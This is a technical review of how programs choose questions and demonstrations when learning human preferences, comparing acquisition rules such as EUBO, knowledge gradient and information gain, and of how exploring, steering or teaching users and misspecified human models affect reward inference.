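Suppose a prosthetic knee has one stiffness setting, from 0 to 10. The program models the wearer's utility with a Gaussian process that has prior mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a radial basis kernel with length scale 1, and it assumes σ = 1 for the errors in her answers. Setting 5 looks promising, so the program asks her to compare it with 4 three times and with 6 twice. She prefers 5 every time.

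With Laplace's approximation, the probability that 5 is better than 4 is now 86 percent, and the probability that 5 is better than 6 is 77 percent. The probability that 1 is better than 9 is still 50 percent. Settings 1 and 9 each have a correlation of only 0.01 with the nearest setting she tried, so her answers hardly affect their estimates. A hundred more questions about settings between 4 and 6 wouldn't change this.

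If she keeps the knee at 5, this does no harm. It would matter if her next leg had only two modes, one very soft and one very stiff. To prepare for that, the program would have had to ask some of its five questions about settings she was unlikely to want, and it would then have less information about the settings near 5.

### Four rules for choosing a question

One rule designed for finding the best option is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. It scores a pair by the average utility of whichever option is really better:

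EUBO(a, b) = E[max{f(a), f(b)}] = μ(a)Φ(z) + μ(b)Φ(−z) + sφ(z).

Here μ is the estimated utility, s is the standard deviation of the gap f(a) − f(b), and z = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / s. A pair scores high if both options have high estimated utility, and higher still if it is uncertain which one is better.

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the rule for experiments with several results that someone has to weigh against each other, such as website tests. In simulations, the most successful strategies used questions about combinations of results that some design could probably achieve, rather than trying to learn the person's preferences over every conceivable combination.

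In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to ordinary preferential Bayesian optimization. They proved that if people never make errors, choosing the pair with the highest EUBO as the last question leads to the final recommendation with the highest expected utility. If answers follow a softmax rule with noise level λ, its expected utility is at most 0.28λ below the best achievable with an error-free answer. They also constructed a case in which expected improvement never reaches the best option. Expected improvement avoids options whose utility is already well known, but comparing a known favourite with a challenger is often the most useful question. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes EUBO as widely used.

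The knowledge gradient takes errors into account. It is the expected rise in the highest estimated utility after one more answer:

KG(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) max E[f(x) | a ≻ b] + P(b ≻ a) max E[f(x) | b ≻ a] − max μ(x), where each maximum is over all options x.

Because the posterior after a comparison isn't normal, researchers had relied on approximations such as EUBO. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula. They noticed that the answer "a" is the same event as f(a) − f(b) + ε ≥ 0, where ε is the normal error in the comparison. The estimate for any option x is therefore the mean of one normal variable given that another, correlated with it, is positive, and statisticians already had a formula for that:

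E[f(x) | a ≻ b] = μ(x) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov(f(x), f(a) − f(b)) / √(s² + 2σ²), where τ = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s² + 2σ²).

The formula is exact only for the next answer. The posterior it starts from is still a normal approximation.

Thompson sampling needs much less calculation. The program draws a random utility function from the posterior and picks the option that is best under it. To get a second option to compare with the first, the program either makes another draw or reuses the winner of the last comparison. Each draw selects an option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best.

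Information gain is the usual rule for learning the whole function. With H for entropy, the uncertainty of an answer in bits, it is

IG(a, b) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)].

The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person is unsure of her answer, which would make it hard to predict even if the program knew her utilities exactly. The best question is therefore one she can answer easily but whose answer is hard for the program to predict.

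An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the commuter has four routes, the program's uncertainty about each is independent of the others, and σ = 1. Route A has an estimated utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Route B has an estimate of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and routes C and D each have an estimate of −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Question | EUBO | Knowledge gradient | Information gain |
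|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.18 | 0.009 | 0.13 bits |
| A or C | 1.03 | 0 | 0.17 bits |
| C or D | −0.65 | 0 | 0.43 bits |

EUBO and the knowledge gradient both select A and B. Information gain selects C and D, the two routes she probably likes least, because their estimated rewards are the most uncertain. The recommendation would remain A whatever she answered.

The two optimising rules choose the same pair but value it differently. The EUBO score exceeds the current best estimate of 1 by 0.18, which is about twenty times the knowledge gradient, because EUBO treats her answer as certain to be right. This makes little difference when one pair is clearly best, but it can lead EUBO to choose a pair of options that are almost the same.

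Wu and Gardner observed this on a test function with two inputs. After both rules had found the right region, EUBO chose pairs close to the estimated best point, while the knowledge gradient chose pairs on either side of it. EUBO still finished slightly closer to the optimum, with a gap of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191. The simulated person in that test made no errors, although the knowledge gradient was calculated as if she did. On six benchmark functions with simulated errors, the knowledge gradient beat nearly all the alternatives over 100 questions. Expected improvement was also competitive there, even though Wu and Gardner hadn't adapted it to comparisons, so its failure in the constructed case doesn't mean it usually fails.

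### Learning and optimising on the same tasks

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues introduced a method for learning the whole reward in a conference paper, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), and later added a version for optimisation. Their 2023 paper, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, compares the two aims.

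The method describes each robot movement by a few features, such as speed and angle, and models the reward as a Gaussian process over them. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so the model fixes the reward at 0 for one arbitrary reference point r. It does this through the kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−θ‖x − y‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − r‖² − θ‖y − r‖²).

Here, θ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The two terms cancel at x = y = r, so the variance there is zero. This is the kernel that results from starting with an ordinary radial basis function and observing a reward of exactly 0 at r.

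Bıyık and colleagues point out that this rules out no preferences, since one can shift any reward function to be 0 at r. It does alter the prior slightly. The difference in reward between r and a distant movement has a prior standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.41 for two movements far from r and from each other. Under the prior, rewards therefore tend to differ less between r and another movement than between two other movements, though a few answers should correct this.

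The learning version selects the question with the highest information gain about the whole reward. Ideally, an optimising version would maximise information about which movement is best, but that takes too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues instead fixed one of the two options as the movement with the highest estimated reward, and chose the other by information gain. This avoids questions that compare two movements with low estimated rewards.

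They tested both versions on a simulated car (four features), a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets (two) and a swimming robot (ten). Each program chose from 1,000 stored movements and asked a simulated person up to 200 questions. They used test questions to measure how well a program had learned the reward. These questions covered a deliberately varied set of movements, because most of the stored ones were dull, such as a car edging back and forth. They measured optimisation by regret, the difference in true reward between the best movement and the one the program recommended.

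| | Learning version | Optimising version | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers to test questions | good | poor | poor |
| Regret, car | lowest after many questions | lowest after few questions | higher than both in the end |
| Regret, tossing | similar | similar | similar |
| Regret, swimmer | higher | lowest throughout | low at first, then higher |
| Time to choose a question | about 83 seconds | 0.12 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |

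For the car, learning the whole reward eventually led to a better recommendation. The optimising version could settle on a good movement without exploring a region that it had wrongly rated as poor, while the learning version explored that region anyway. With ten features, 200 questions may not have been enough for this advantage to appear.

The learning version was slower because it scored about 500,000 pairs before each question, while the optimising version scored only 1,000. Few people would wait 83 seconds between questions.

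Bıyık and colleagues then ran a study in which ten people taught a robot arm a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot wasn't given the targets' locations and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing, in shuffled order. Afterwards, they rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

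| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum of features, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the first method were statistically significant. The comparison with random questions is more informative than the one with a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can't favour medium values, as with the handshakes, and so couldn't have succeeded with most targets. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers per method. The study shows that 15 well-chosen questions can teach the robot a two-feature reward. Because it left out the optimising version, it doesn't show whether the robot would have found a better shot by looking only for the best one.

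### Asking only about differences that matter

A program can also aim for something in between and learn only the parts of the reward that affect what it will do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food in a small maze and can ask how much its owner likes cherries, pears, apples and corn. Both plans that might be best collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. To learn the whole reward, it would have to ask about all four.

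Their algorithm draws several reward functions from the posterior and plans for each one. It finds the two plans whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question that reduces this uncertainty the most. In one task, a simulated swimmer had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, regret was 2.4 with this rule, 13.3 with questions chosen for information gain about the reward, and 11.8 with random questions. The estimated reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

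The gain required about 40 hours of computing per run, compared with two to three for the other rules. In a larger test on eight standard robot tasks, the rule learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward learned this way in one environment may not be the best one to use in another, because the program ignored whatever didn't matter in the first.

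*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer supply an alignment metric, a number that is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters to the designer. The program then picks the question that would lead to the most agreement, on average, between two reward functions drawn at random from the updated posterior. If such pairs would always agree, the program can stop, even if their parameters still differ.

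For example, suppose the commuter's penalty for a left turn is either 1 or 3 minutes, her penalty for a U-turn is either 5 or 10, and all four combinations are equally likely. An error-free answer about either penalty provides one bit, so the two questions have the same information gain. Suppose also that no sensible route in the new town has a U-turn, and that her ranking of the routes depends only on the left-turn penalty. Two random draws from the posterior will then always rank the routes the same way after a question about left turns, but only half the time after a question about U-turns.

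Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics. One measures how well each reward predicts the answers that the other would lead to. Another is the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping and changes of scale. The third is the ρ-projection from BO-IRL, which used it to group rewards that rate a set of trips alike. Computing these metrics requires no planning. The program draws one set of rewards from the current posterior and reweights it for each possible answer, instead of drawing a new sample for every question it considers.

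In all three experiments, the program asked about one setting and had to use the reward it learned in another. In one, it learned where to place a spoon for a patient by asking about one make of robot arm, then had to do the task with a different make. In another, it learned from comments in a veterinary forum what makes writing good, then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The new rules beat information gain in every experiment, by up to 85 percent.

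However, the comparison favoured the new rules because their metrics used examples from the second setting, while plain information gain ignored that setting. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowing where the reward will be used, which a designer may not know. The experiments also used simulated people and took the alignment metrics themselves as the scores, so they didn't test whether the second robot would feed anyone better.

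### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

The same disagreement arises when the person gives demonstrations instead of comparing options. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the program selects the situation for the next demonstration. For instance, it might select a particular junction for the commuter to drive home from because it can't yet predict how she would handle the left turns nearby.

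*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) chooses the starting state with the highest expected information gain about the reward. To estimate this gain, the program draws reward functions from the posterior and simulates demonstrations under each. It then compares each demonstration's probability under the reward that generated it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. If the two are usually similar, the sampled rewards lead to much the same behaviour from that state, so a real demonstration would reveal little about which reward is correct.

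This takes many simulations for every possible starting state, so Bajgar, Gould and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to allocate them. The function being optimized is the value of asking a question, not the loss or the person's utility. The program treats each simulated demonstration as a noisy measurement of that value and runs the next simulation from the state with the largest upper confidence bound, using κ = 3. On small boards, simulating equally from every state needed about twice as many simulations to do as well. The surrogate is simpler than a Gaussian process because it estimates each state separately, so a simulation from one square doesn't change the estimate for its neighbour.

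One of the boards had a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. An earlier rule, which requests demonstrations where the person's actions are hardest to predict, chose the jail every time. All actions there have the same result, so the person picks among them at random and the program learns nothing. That rule uses only the first term of the information gain formula. The second term corrects the mistake by subtracting the unpredictability that would remain even if the reward were known.

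A second paper by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a separate rule for each aim. Reward-EIG maximises information about the reward, while PAC-EIG maximises information about the mistakes in the program's current policy. This information concerns whether the policy's choice in each state is at least as good as each alternative action, slightly worse, or worse by more than a set tolerance.

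They proved that PAC-EIG eventually yields a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. While no policy meets this standard, at least one state must exist where a demonstration provides a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must come to an end. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of questions is at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

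where h is the initial uncertainty, at most ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1).

This bound is the first for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators, but it is far too loose for planning a study. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion questions. On a board with 100 squares and β = 4, a version of the rule met the ε = δ = 0.1 standard after about 50 questions.

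That version gives more weight to states the policy is likely to visit. On this board, where every trip began from one of two squares, it had much lower regret than Reward-EIG. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG. On another board, where trips could begin anywhere, the two aims gave similar results on both measures. This suggests the choice of aim matters most when the person will encounter only a small fraction of the possible situations.

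Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose environments instead of starting states, to find a reward that works in all of them. Their program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still poorly known. They proved that the worst error across the environments then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

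In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. In such a maze, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she values all the ordinary squares equally. That demonstration would be no use to a program designed only to find the best route.

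After 100 demonstrations in a varied set of ten environments, Villin and colleagues also tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. The worst loss was 0.126 without the first phase, 0.136 with it and 0.196 when the program took the environments in turn. The proof covers only the version with the first phase, so the version with the best results has no guarantee. All the environments were small, and the demonstrators were simulated with a known noise level.

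### Matching the aim to the use

For a prosthetic knee that stays at one setting, EUBO or the knowledge gradient is the sensible choice, especially if the wearer will answer only a dozen questions. Information gain about the whole reward suits a researcher who wants to understand someone's preferences, or a navigation program that will have to rank routes not known in advance. If the designer already has examples of those routes, the rule from Ellis and colleagues should waste fewer questions. With the simulated car, the broader search found the better option when given enough questions, so optimisation is not always a safe default.

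None of these studies compared the aims in human participants. Bıyık and colleagues gave their ten participants only the learning version, and Thatte and colleagues judged their three rules for the prosthetic leg only by the final setting. A direct test would have each participant answer the same number of questions under the knowledge gradient, information gain and an alignment metric, in random order. The experimenters would record each rule's recommendation after 15 questions and after 50. They would then remove every option close to a participant's favourite and have that participant rate what each rule recommends from the rest.

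If the knowledge gradient scored higher on the first rating and lower on the second, the choice of method would depend on how likely the favourite is to become unavailable. If it scored higher on both, there would be little reason to learn the whole reward for this kind of use. The test would need more people than the mini-golf study, where the average ratings had standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points. About 40 participants would halve those errors.

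## Users who explore, teach or steer the system

Every rule for choosing questions depends on interpreting the answers correctly. Nearly every method so far treats a choice as a noisy sign of how much the person values what she chose. Even the simulated menu users, which had limited vision and memory, never looked at an item out of curiosity or clicked on one to influence the menu.

Keeping the human model this simple is useful because almost all the data can then go towards estimating the reward. The softmax and probit rules add only one number to the reward parameters, β or σ, and researchers often fix it in advance. This helps explain how a robot could learn someone's taste in mini-golf shots from 15 questions.

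Unlike an assumption of perfect rationality, the softmax rule also tolerates some mistakes about the person. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones, assuming unlimited data. If the person takes every action at least sometimes but takes the best one most often, a program that assumes the softmax rule will infer a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the person's errors follow some other pattern. For example, the commuter might take the best route on 70 percent of mornings, however large its advantage. The program would misjudge the size of the advantage but still recommend the right route. If it must rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best, the program can be wrong only about β.

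People who explore, teach or steer the system can violate even the looser condition, because the action they take most often may be one they don't value for its own sake.

### Trying an option to learn about it

Suppose the commuter knows that the motorway is worth 5 to her. She guesses that the forest road, which she has never driven, is worth 4, with a standard deviation of 3. If she explores like an upper confidence bound with κ = 1, the forest road scores 7 and she takes it. A program that assumes noisy choices will treat the drive as evidence that the forest road is worth more than 5 to her, but the drive shows only that her guess was above 2.

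Earlier experiments had found that Bayesian optimization describes human searches fairly well, so Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) treated the person as the optimiser in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*. Their method uses the points a person tried to infer which acquisition function that person was using.

Twenty-eight people searched for an invisible target in a nine-inch circle on a screen. Each click earned a score that rose steadily as clicks got closer to the target, and each had to land within 0.2 inches of the previous one. A round lasted between three and ten moves, and participants didn't know how many they would get. Each person played between 228 and 716 rounds.

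The second move of each round was the informative one. The first move is a guess that shows how the score changes along one line. If the score rose, continuing along that line will probably raise it again. Turning by 90 degrees has no expected gain, but it reveals how the score changes in the other direction, so the participant can then head almost straight for the target. The researchers varied the steepness of the score from round to round so that nobody could work out the target's direction from the first move alone.

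The inference has three steps:

1. Assume that the participant pictures the score nearby as a sloping plane, and update that picture after the first move.
2. For each candidate acquisition function, calculate the angle it would choose for the second move. The candidates were expected improvement, upper confidence bounds and probability of improvement, which picks the point most likely to beat the best score by a set margin.
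3. Give each candidate a likelihood that is highest when the participant's real angles match the calculated ones, and compute a posterior over the candidates.

Many participants turned further than any of these functions could explain. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore added a minimum turn, with one value for rounds where the first move had raised the score and another for rounds where it had lowered it. This raised the total log-likelihood of held-out rounds from −2,036 to −1,709. In the new model, the best fit for 25 of the 28 people was a confidence bound with κ = 0, which means they went where they expected the highest score, subject to their minimum turn, with no bonus for uncertainty.

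Six people explored a lot, regardless of whether the first move had raised or lowered the score, and nine hardly explored at all. The table shows the average gain in points for each group.

| | Nine who hardly explored | Six who always explored |
|---|---|---|
| Second move | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Third move | 9.7 | 12.4 |
| Second to tenth moves, total | 53.6 | 57.8 |

The explorers gave up points on the second move and recovered them on the third. Across all participants, exploring was not significantly related to total gain. One person turned at nearly a right angle every time, gaining an average of 0.1 points on the second move and 13.8 on the third. A program that modeled choices as noisy would infer from the second moves alone that this person didn't care about the score.

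Sandholtz and colleagues could isolate exploration because all the participants wanted points, and the score was simple enough for the researchers to assume what participants believed after one click. In the commuter's case, both her reward and her expectations of the forest road are unknown. A single drive on that road could mean that she likes forests, is curious, or wrongly expects the road to be quick. Repeated drives are better evidence of what she likes, because her curiosity should fade as she gets to know the road.

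### Untrue answers that help the search

An explorer's choices may mislead a program without her trying to influence it. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people give untrue answers on purpose. Their example is someone who clicks "like" on a *Hobbit* film she didn't enjoy because she wants the system to recommend more fantasy.

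In one study, 21 participants helped a Bayesian optimization program find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see. In each round, the program used an upper confidence bound to choose a position and prompted them to enter the curve's height there. They could enter any height with a slider, but their score depended only on the highest true point the program had tried so far. The screen also showed the Gaussian process's current mean and uncertainty, so participants could learn how their answers affected the program's next choice.

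Each person completed 10 searches of 10 questions and 20 of 5 questions. For comparison, the researchers ran the same program on the same curves with true answers and averaged the results over 25 runs. Participants scored higher overall than these runs (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster (p = 0.031). Their answers were off by an average of 19.7 on a scale where 100 was the largest error the screen allowed. The errors were strongly skewed, so a minority of large exaggerations probably accounts for much of that average. Moderate steering was associated with the best results.

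People who knew about Gaussian processes didn't score significantly higher overall, but they seemed to need fewer questions (p = 0.042). Two participants did worse than the program did when given true answers. One said they hadn't understood the task, and the other had given random answers in some sessions to see how the program would behave.

These participants could steer because they could see the peak. Someone who is still working out what she likes has no known peak to steer toward. In a small pilot that didn't display the Gaussian process, people were also much worse at steering. Designers must therefore choose between hiding the program's state, which may make answers more honest, and showing it, which may make the search faster.

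The study measured how quickly the program found the peak, but not how accurately it learned the rest of the curve. That accuracy also matters for a program meant to learn a person's reward.

### What a rating of 8 can mean

Suppose the commuter's program asks her to rate routes in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Route A is worth 5 to her. Route B, which is similar to A, is worth 9, and route C, which is unlike either, is worth 3. She knows these values but the program doesn't. It starts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for every route, and a correlation of 0.61 between A and B. It assumes that her ratings are honest, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5, and suggests the route with the highest upper confidence bound, using κ = 2.

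The program first asks about A. If she truthfully answered 5, the bounds would be 6.0 for A, 8.2 for B and 9.0 for C, and the program would next suggest C, which she dislikes. She instead answers 8, which raises the bounds to 8.8 for A and 9.9 for B, so the program suggests B. Any rating from 7 to 10 would lead it to suggest B.

A naive learner treats the 8 as an honest rating. A steering-aware learner assumes that she picked the rating to get the better suggestion, so the 8 shows that she prefers B to C but is not direct evidence about A. Its estimate for A still rises slightly, because A is similar to B. A cautious learner starts with equal probabilities for honesty and steering. A rating of 8 is about twice as likely if she is steering, so the probability of steering rises to 65 percent.

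| Learner | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 7.8 ± 0.5 | 6.7 ± 1.6 | 5.0 ± 2.0 |
| Steering-aware | 5.7 ± 1.9 | 6.1 ± 1.7 | 3.9 ± 1.7 |
| Cautious | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 6.3 ± 1.7 | 4.3 ± 1.9 |
| True value | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The naive learner's estimate for A is nearly six standard deviations from the truth. This error does no harm while B is open, because she gets to drive B. But if B closes for roadworks and the program already knows of another route worth 7, the naive learner sends her along A, while the other two learners choose the better route.

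If she had really valued A at 8, the naive learner would have been right, and the steering-aware learner would have ignored her honest answer and sent her along a route she liked less.

### Treating answers as lessons

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues generalized this reasoning in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019). They model the person as a teacher who plans her answers, and her planning problem is a Markov decision process. The state is the history of questions and answers, an action is an answer, and the transitions describe how the program updates its model and picks the next question. Her reward is the value of the options the program asks about next.

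The learner assumes she picks answers by the softmax rule. Q is now the total value of the options that will follow if she gives a particular answer and then answers as well as possible. Learning from her answers is then inverse reinforcement learning, with answers in place of physical actions. If she plans only one step ahead, Q is the expected value of the next option. As in route A, the value of the option she is rating doesn't affect her choice of answer, because the program has already asked about it.

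A good teacher can convey more than an honest respondent. Suppose a user is asked about two unrelated options, one at a time, and can answer only yes or no. A teacher says yes to the better option and no to the worse one. If the program knows this and she makes no errors, it can identify the better option from one answer about either of them. A program that expects honest but noisy answers has to ask about both several times.

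Peltola and colleagues tested the model on a word search. A simulated person has a target word in mind, and the program asks up to 30 times whether another word is relevant to it. An honest person says yes with a probability that depends on how similar the word is to the target, while a teacher chooses answers by planning one step ahead. The program can assume the person is honest, assume they are teaching, or learn the probability of each along with the target.

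| Person | Program assumes honesty | Program assumes teaching | Program allows for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | baseline | much worse | about the same as the baseline |
| Teaching | much better | better still | about as good as assuming teaching |

Teaching improved both the search and the program's ranking of all the words, even when the program treated answers as honest. In the route example, by contrast, steering made an estimate worse. Teaching probably helped here because few words resembled the target, so honest answers were nearly always no and gave the program little information. In another setting, where more words were relevant, teaching a program that treated answers as honest helped less.

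The worst combination in the table is an honest person with a program that expects teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a similar result for a cooperative game between a person and a robot. A robot that wrongly expects teaching always does worse than one that takes a teacher's actions literally. A designer who must choose one assumption without knowing how people will behave is safer assuming honesty.

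Peltola and colleagues also ran a study with people. Ten students and researchers each received 20 target words in turn and answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each. They used a program that assumed honesty and one that also allowed for teaching, in random order, without knowing which was which. The second program asked about more relevant words, and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level after 12 questions. Participants were told to help the program find the word as fast as possible and could earn an extra cinema ticket for doing so. The result shows that the model helps when people have a reason to teach, but the study didn't measure how often they teach unprompted.

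The method assumes that the commuter is teaching a program that takes her answers at face value, which is no longer true once the program accounts for her teaching. If she notices that her exaggerated ratings have less effect, she may exaggerate more. The program could model this too, but each extra layer of modelling takes more computation and relies on another guess about what she thinks the program is doing.

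### An assistant that models its partner

The program can also plan its own actions around the person's likely choices. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) had an assistant and a simulated partner search together for the highest point of a function with two inputs. In each of 20 rounds, the assistant chose the first input, then the partner chose the second, and both saw the result. The assistant can ruin a round by choosing a first input that is promising only when paired with a second input the partner is unlikely to choose.

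The assistant assumes that its partner also has a Gaussian process and an upper confidence bound. It infers two numbers from the partner's choices. One is how much the partner explores. The other is how slowly the partner's beliefs change, written α:

new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × correctly updated belief.

If a result should raise an estimate from 5 to 8, a partner with α = 0.1 raises it to 7.7, while one with α = 0.6 raises it only to 6.2. The assistant combines these numbers with the results so far to estimate what the partner currently believes, then simulates future rounds to choose its next input.

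On a scale where the highest point scores 100, the best point found averaged 77 with this assistant. It averaged 69 with an assistant that picked the most promising input without considering its partner, and 64 with one that chose at random. A single program that controlled both inputs and had both parties' prior information averaged 89. The assistant that ignored its partner led in the early rounds but tended to get stuck at a lower peak. When neither party knew anything about the function beforehand, it did slightly better than this assistant, 72 to 70.

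Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also tested an assistant that was given the partner's true parameters and knowledge. Averaged over seven arrangements of prior knowledge, it scored 76.3, compared with 76.6 for the assistant that had to infer them. They took this as a sign that the inferred model captured what mattered about the partner. But an accurate model of the partner may hardly matter in this task, and most of the gain may have come from planning ahead. Testing an assistant that plans ahead with a deliberately wrong model of its partner would help to separate these explanations.

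The simulated partners followed the kind of model the assistant assumed. The assistant took about a minute per move, which is too slow for real users, and it treated the goal as known. To help the commuter, it would have to infer her reward, beliefs and habits at the same time.

### From a wrong human model to a wrong reward

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how fast the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measured the human model's error using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted action probabilities are correct and grows as they get worse.

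The discouraging result is for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to an exact angle. For any record of demonstrations and any human model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward the program would infer badly wrong. The squared error in θ would be more than half the largest possible squared distance between two settings of θ. The proof constructs such a person by raising the probability of choosing exactly the recorded angles, but only under rewards the program would otherwise have rejected. The change affects such a thin slice of the possible actions around each angle that it barely alters the overall divergence from the model. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks would have to match the dataset.

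The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as a function of θ, with a curvature of at least some number c. If this holds for both the model and the person, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × expected divergence.

For example, the commuter chooses between a 12-minute route with four left turns and a 15-minute route with one. With β = 0.5 and a left-turn penalty known to lie between 0 and 3 minutes, c is about 0.1 for the softmax rule. If her true penalty is 1.92 minutes, the rule predicts that she will take the longer route on 80 percent of mornings, but out of habit she takes it on only 74 percent. The divergence is about 0.01, so if her real behaviour also satisfies the condition, the bound on the expected squared error is 0.2, equivalent to an error of about 0.45 minutes. With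 a long record, the program would estimate 1.70 minutes, an error of 0.22.

The guarantee gets much weaker when people plan far ahead. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence from assuming the wrong discount factor γ. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.95, the bound is 800, which is too large to be useful.

Their experiments were more reassuring than this bound. In small grid tasks, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad, whose position the program had to infer. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the players'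 real behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell. However, this test covered one unknown number and one direct path from a wrong model to the right one, and a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure of following such a path.

Skalse and Abate found in 2022 that none of the standard human models could guarantee the right optimal policies if the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities were wrong. Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.5 five steps later, because the later one is worth only 0.89 to her today. A program that assumes γ = 0.99 will conclude that she values the later reward at no more than 1.05. Researchers often choose γ for convenience, so this mistake is likely.

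That analysis counted an inferred reward as either right or wrong. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how wrong it was, and concluded that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticised Hong and colleagues' distance measure. Doubling every reward can move θ a long way without changing how policies rank. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for lake roads are only 0.02 apart, but rank the roads in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure first removes potential-based shaping and differences of scale. It is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies the same way, and 1 for a reward and its opposite.

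The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues' result is about average errors under a condition that excludes worst-case people and rewards, while Skalse and Abate ask for guarantees that cover every reward in a chosen set. The choice of set can matter. For example, if only one step in the task can earn a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. Searches with Bayesian optimization use small families of rewards, which may remove some of the bad cases. But a small family can also exclude the person's true reward, and then a better model of the person won't recover it.

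### The price of a richer model

The human model can include exploration, steering and other habits. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives some support for this approach. In simulations with randomly generated tasks and a driving task, wrongly assuming the softmax rule did far more damage to reward inference than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes the softmax rule infers that she values the two about equally. A program that accounts for how far she can see avoids this mistake.

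But in those simulations, the better program was given the true type of irrationality. In practice, a program has to guess or learn the type, and it cannot separate a person's goals from her errors using a single record of behaviour without further assumptions.

More data don't necessarily reveal that the candidate rules leave out the one a person is using. Sandholtz and colleagues simulated people who searched by probability of improvement, then left that rule out of the candidates. In one case, with ten observations, the 95 percent credible region usually included settings of both remaining rules. With 1,000 observations, it always included some form of expected improvement and never a confidence bound, so the extra data narrowed the result to one wrong rule. Checking predictions on held-out behaviour, as they did with their real participants, can reveal a poor fit, but it won't detect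 a wrong rule that predicts well.

Richer models also need more answers. Sandholtz and colleagues already knew the reward, and they had at least 228 rounds from each person to estimate five numbers about how that person searched. Someone tuning a prosthetic knee might answer 50 questions in total, and the program has to use those answers mainly to learn the reward.

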